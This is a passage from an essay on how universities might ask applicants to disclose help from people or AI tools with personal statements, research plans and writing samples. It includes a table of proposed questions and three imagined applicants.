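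Karl Furstenberg, Dartmouth's dean of admissions, thought Duke was overreacting. He believed most students did their own work, and Dartmouth applicants already signed a statement saying they had. *P.S. Dad tweaked paragraph three* (The Christian Science Monitor, 2002) reports that some applicants told Duke they had resisted adults who wanted to make an essay less risky or change its tone. The newspaper doubted that everyone who had used a consultant would admit it. Duke's question is still a useful model, because it first treats help as normal and then asks what the help was.

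### A question for each document

A university that decided to ask could use the questions below. All of them cover help from people as well as AI.

| | Personal statement | Research plan | Writing sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | "Did another person or an AI tool write, rewrite or translate any sentences in your statement? Tick all that apply: teacher or counsellor, family or friend, paid adviser, AI tool, nobody." | "Did another person or an AI tool supply any part of your research question, your account of earlier work or your method? In up to 50 words, say what, and how you checked it." | "Did another person or an AI tool change the wording or argument of this text? Say how, and attach your last draft from before the change if you have it." |
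| Trigger | Sentences by someone or something else in the final text | Ideas or reading by someone or something else in the plan | Wording or arguments by someone or something else in the sample |
| No need to disclose | Comments, suggested topics, spelling and grammar corrections, accessibility tools | Translation, language editing, accessibility tools | Spelling and grammar corrections, accessibility tools, comments that the applicant acted on alone |
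| Who sees the answer, and when | Staff who compile statistics, after all decisions | Interviewers, after the department has chosen whom to interview | The committee, after each reader has recorded a first assessment |
| Promise | "Nobody deciding on your application will see your answer unless you ask us to show it." | "We will use your answer to prepare interview questions, not to choose whom to interview." | "We will not reject you because you disclosed help. We may rely less on the parts it changed." |

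The triggers for disclosure depend on what the help contributed to the document, and they avoid words such as "substantial". For a research plan, applicants would disclose help with the research but not with the English. The computer scientists whom Mohapatra and Pruthi surveyed also thought disclosure more necessary for research design and analysis than for writing. An applicant whose current supervisor suggested the topic would disclose that too, and a scientist reading the plan would think it ordinary.

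A department can promise less about the writing sample because the committee is judging the writing. If the department promised that the answer would have no effect, readers would have to give applicants credit for sentences they knew the applicants had not written. Having readers record an assessment before they see the disclosure would at least show how much each of them changed their mind afterwards. If scores fell sharply even when the help had been slight, the department would have evidence that its readers were penalising the disclosure itself.

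Sealing the answers about personal statements would protect applicants, but the university would have to store the answers where readers could not open them, and applicants would have to trust that it had done so.

### Three imagined applicants

Linh is applying for a doctorate in geography. She wrote her personal statement and research plan in Vietnamese, translated both with AI and checked the English herself. She ticks "AI tool" on the statement's form, and nobody deciding on her application sees the answer. She answers "no" for the research plan, because the research question, reading and method are hers and translation is exempt. Caltech would consider her translated statement unethical, but she can answer these questions truthfully without hurting her application. Readers may still overestimate her English, so the department should judge it by her language test.

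If software flagged Linh's statement as AI-written, she could ask the university to open her answer, and she could send the Vietnamese original. Her writing sample, a thesis chapter that she also translated with AI, needs a disclosure that the committee will see. She attaches the original, and the committee judges the chapter on its argument rather than its English style. A department that mainly wanted to see how she writes in English would need another sample.

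Owen is 17 and applying to an American college. His parents paid about $6,400 for a consultant, who helped him choose an essay topic, commented on four drafts and rewrote the opening paragraph. If the college asked only about AI, Owen could truthfully answer "no". Under the joint question, he has to tick "paid adviser" because the consultant rewrote the opening. Using that paragraph may also break the Common App's fraud policy, but the Common App form has no question about such help.

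If the consultant had only talked to Owen, and Owen had written every sentence himself, he would tick "nobody", even after 27 hours of advice that influenced the whole essay. So would an applicant who had spent the same time discussing topics with a chatbot. Duke's old question would have covered both, because it asked about advice as well as wording. But almost every applicant gets some advice, so a college would have to read thousands of descriptions to find the few that mattered.

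Ruth is applying for a master's degree in history at a university that forbids AI drafting. She gave a chatbot some notes about her grandmother's shop and submitted its essay with a few words changed. If she ticks "AI tool", the university counts her answer in its statistics but doesn't penalise her for breaking the rule, because it has promised not to act on her answer. If she ticks "nobody", she also avoids a penalty, but the statistics are wrong. A university that wanted to enforce its ban would need evidence from outside the form, such as an interview. Pioneer Academics cites a test by *The Times* in which an application written entirely by ChatGPT, in the name of Homer Simpson, reached the interview stage at Imperial College London.

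Ruth's writing sample is a 15-page essay, also drafted by the chatbot. If she discloses this, the committee will ask for an earlier draft, which she doesn't have, and will be left with almost nothing to judge her writing by. She therefore has a strong reason to lie, and asking about AI use will not stop her if she is willing to. The committee would have a better chance of finding out how the essay was written by asking her why she chose her sources and what she left out.
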